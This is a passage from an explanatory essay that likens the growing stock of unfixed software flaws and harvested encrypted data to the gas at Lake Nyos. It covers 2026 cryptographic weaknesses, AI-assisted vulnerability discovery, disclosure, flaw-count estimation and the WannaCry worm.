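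Those two messages are consistent, though they sound contradictory. Replacing cryptography takes years, so an attack that nobody can yet carry out widely may still be a good reason to start at once. Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, quotes the cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti, who called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets.

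The NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms now in use. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. The agency kept its end-of-2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems. Whitehouse added that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic.

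*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects several outsiders' guesses about which algorithms are weak. The programmer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's guidance that the problem may be an attack by ordinary computers on 256-bit elliptic curves, the other main method of encryption on the web. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source that one such curve, P-256, was "broken", but noted that cryptographers use the word differently from most people. They call a cipher broken once someone finds an attack faster than it should allow, even if the attack would still take far too long to carry out. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and was briefed on the matter, advises people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. None of this is official, and the short RSA keys are the only ones that public evidence shows can feasibly be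 broken.

### The stock that grows while a cipher holds

The encrypted data that adversaries collect resembles the gas at Lake Nyos more than an undiscovered weakness in a cipher does, because the data accumulates every year while the weakness stays the same size. The NSA says adversaries already collect encrypted information to decrypt when they are able to. They keep their collections secret, and a working attack on one cipher could expose years of collected data at once.

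The Canadian mathematician Michele Mosca summed up the danger in a simple inequality:

x + y > z

Here x is how many years the data must stay secret, y is how many years the switch to a safe method will take, and z is how many years remain before an attack works. If x + y is greater than z, some data will be exposed while it must still be secret. Suppose an organisation meets the British deadline at the end of 2030 and its data must stay secret for ten years. An attack that became practical before the end of 2040 would expose some of that data too early. If the organisation finished the switch by mid-2027, this risk would end in mid-2037.

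Switching to a new cipher stops the store of vulnerable data from growing but doesn't protect the data adversaries have already copied. The equivalent at Nyos would be blocking the springs that carry gas into the lake without installing a pipe to release the gas already there. The stolen data becomes less dangerous only slowly, as the secrets in it go out of date.

### Disclosure, patches and new standards

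Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's maintainers first, so they have time to write a patch. Like the degassing pipes, this is meant to remove a danger gradually before an accident or an attacker releases it. Anthropic extended the idea in April 2026, when it held Mythos Preview back from general release. It gave early access to about a dozen large organisations and some 40 others that maintain important software, so they could search their own code before attackers did.

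That head start may be short. In August, more than 100 companies warned in an open letter of "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses". Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) puts that window at only months. The companies also pointed out that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Finding flaws is now often easier than fixing them. If AI reports flaws faster than maintainers can fix them, the backlog grows, and a list of known but unfixed flaws is a more attractive target than scattered flaws nobody had found. Someone also has to check each report. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that checking is easy when an attack runs in a few hours, because anyone can try the code. For a subtler result, even a computer-checked proof may need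 a human expert to confirm that it proves the right statement.

The pipes at Lake Nyos remove gas for good, whereas a software patch protects only those who install it. A patch can also help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. Some people feared that the pipes would trigger an eruption, which did not happen, but every published fix gives attackers a chance to exploit the flaw before slower users update.

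Cryptography is slower to replace than most software. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved up their switch to new cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports a deadline of 1 January for American national security systems under the NSA's new set of approved algorithms. Some equipment can't be updated. The NSA warns that the code a device uses to check its own software may be impossible to change, so owners may have to replace the hardware. It also wants new systems to have enough memory and processing power to change algorithms later, since the replacements may one day fail too.

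The switch to post-quantum standards had begun before the December discoveries, because governments were worried about quantum computers. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order to speed it up, and the NSA announced further measures around the start of October. Green had written in July that there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", the breaking of codes (quoted in Willison, 2026). The timing was partly luck, because if the same weaknesses had come to light ten years earlier, there would have been no finished post-quantum standards to move to.

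Secrecy also has drawbacks. Soghoian fears that people who don't know what is wrong will rush the upgrade and take important systems down. The American standards institute, NIST, has told organisations to hurry and promised an earlier retirement date for vulnerable methods, but it has not said which of them the new findings affect. Withholding the attack itself is sensible, but there is less reason to withhold the names of the algorithms. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) describes existing guidance for operators to remove certain methods, and skilled attackers can draw the same inferences from it as Valsorda did. Ordinary organisations, which need to know what to replace first, are less able to do so.

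Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and kept them secret for its own use. There is no public evidence that it did. But a government that can exploit a hidden weakness has a reason to leave it unfixed, whereas nobody at Lake Nyos had a reason to leave the gas in the lake.

### Whether flaws run out

Each flaw that researchers find and fix makes software safer if the stock of flaws is limited, but if the stock is practically endless, their work may do little more than give attackers new ideas. The American computer scientist Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that the records then available gave little sign that flaws were running out.

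A year later, Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter published more encouraging results about OpenBSD. Over the seven and a half years they studied, people reported 140 flaws, 87 of which had been in the code since the start of that period. People found these old flaws less often as time passed, but it still took at least 2.6 years to find half of them.

The 27-year-old flaw that Claude found was also in OpenBSD, and it must have been in the code for most of the years that Ozment and Schechter studied. The falling rate showed that people were running out of flaws they could find with the methods of the time, but not how many more a better method could find.

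In early 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in the Firefox browser, 14 of them high-severity. Within about two months, Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had fixed 271 more that Mythos Preview had identified. The flaws may have been counted differently, but the difference is far too large for the earlier search to have come close to finding them all. Mozilla nevertheless argued that flaws are finite and that defenders can now hope to find every one.

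Whether that hope is reasonable depends on how fast programmers add new flaws. If searchers find and fix a constant share of the remaining flaws each year, the total levels off, as methane may have done in Lake Kivu. With 1,000 new flaws a year and 5% of the total fixed, it settles at 20,000, where fixes match additions. If AI raised the fixed share to 50%, the total would fall to 2,000. But AI also helps people write code faster, and if that led to five times as many new flaws, the total would settle at 10,000. This calculation assumes all flaws are equally easy to find. The OpenBSD case shows they aren't, so the flaws that remain will tend to be the hardest to find.

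Nobody can count undiscovered flaws directly, but two independent searches allow an estimate:

N ≈ n₁ · n₂ / m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of flaws each search found, and m is the number found by both. If one team finds 100 flaws, another finds 80, and 20 are the same, the estimated total is about 400. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way. If some flaws are easier to find than others, both teams will tend to find the easy ones, and the estimate will be too low.

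People searching separately for software flaws used to find few of the same ones. In 2017 the RAND Corporation studied about 200 secret flaws from a private collection and found that outsiders discovered only about 5.7% of them in a year. Other researchers put the rate between 15% and 20% for different software. Low overlap suggests that there are many flaws to find, and it also means that fixing one seldom removes a flaw an attacker already knows about. The overlap would grow if AI models tend to find the same flaws as one another. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found cryptographic weaknesses within a few months of each other, though they have not said whether they found the same ones. If they did, a third developer could probably find them too.

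There are few enough widely used ciphers that people can replace them all, which is impossible with software. But the replacements may have flaws of their own. In 2022 two researchers broke SIKE, a candidate for post-quantum encryption, in about an hour on one computer. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had greatly weakened HAWK, a candidate for digital signatures. Both attacks came before the methods were widely used, which is the purpose of public testing. The standards NIST has adopted have withstood attacks so far, and the December discoveries do not affect them.

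### Attackers and chain reactions

Someone who finds a flaw may keep it secret for years and use it when it will do the most damage, whereas a landslide or storm strikes a lake at random. A long period without known attacks is therefore even weaker evidence of safety than the quiet years at Nyos were. A successful attack may also stay hidden, unlike a limnic eruption, which the people living beside the lake can't miss. The British read German Enigma messages for much of the Second World War while the Germans went on trusting the machine.

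Flaws also lack the self-feeding mechanism that made the eruption at Nyos so large, because exploiting one flaw does not normally expose another. However many accumulate in the world's software, there is no threshold at which they all come out together. A weakness in a common cipher could do great harm at once, but only because so many systems depend on the same mathematics.

Computer worms come closest to a self-feeding release, because each infected machine attacks others. In May 2017 a worm called WannaCry spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and British hospitals had to turn patients away. It used a flaw in Windows that the NSA had found and kept secret until someone stole and published the agency's tools. Microsoft had issued a patch two months before the attack, but a great many computers still had the flaw, so the worm could spread that far using it alone.
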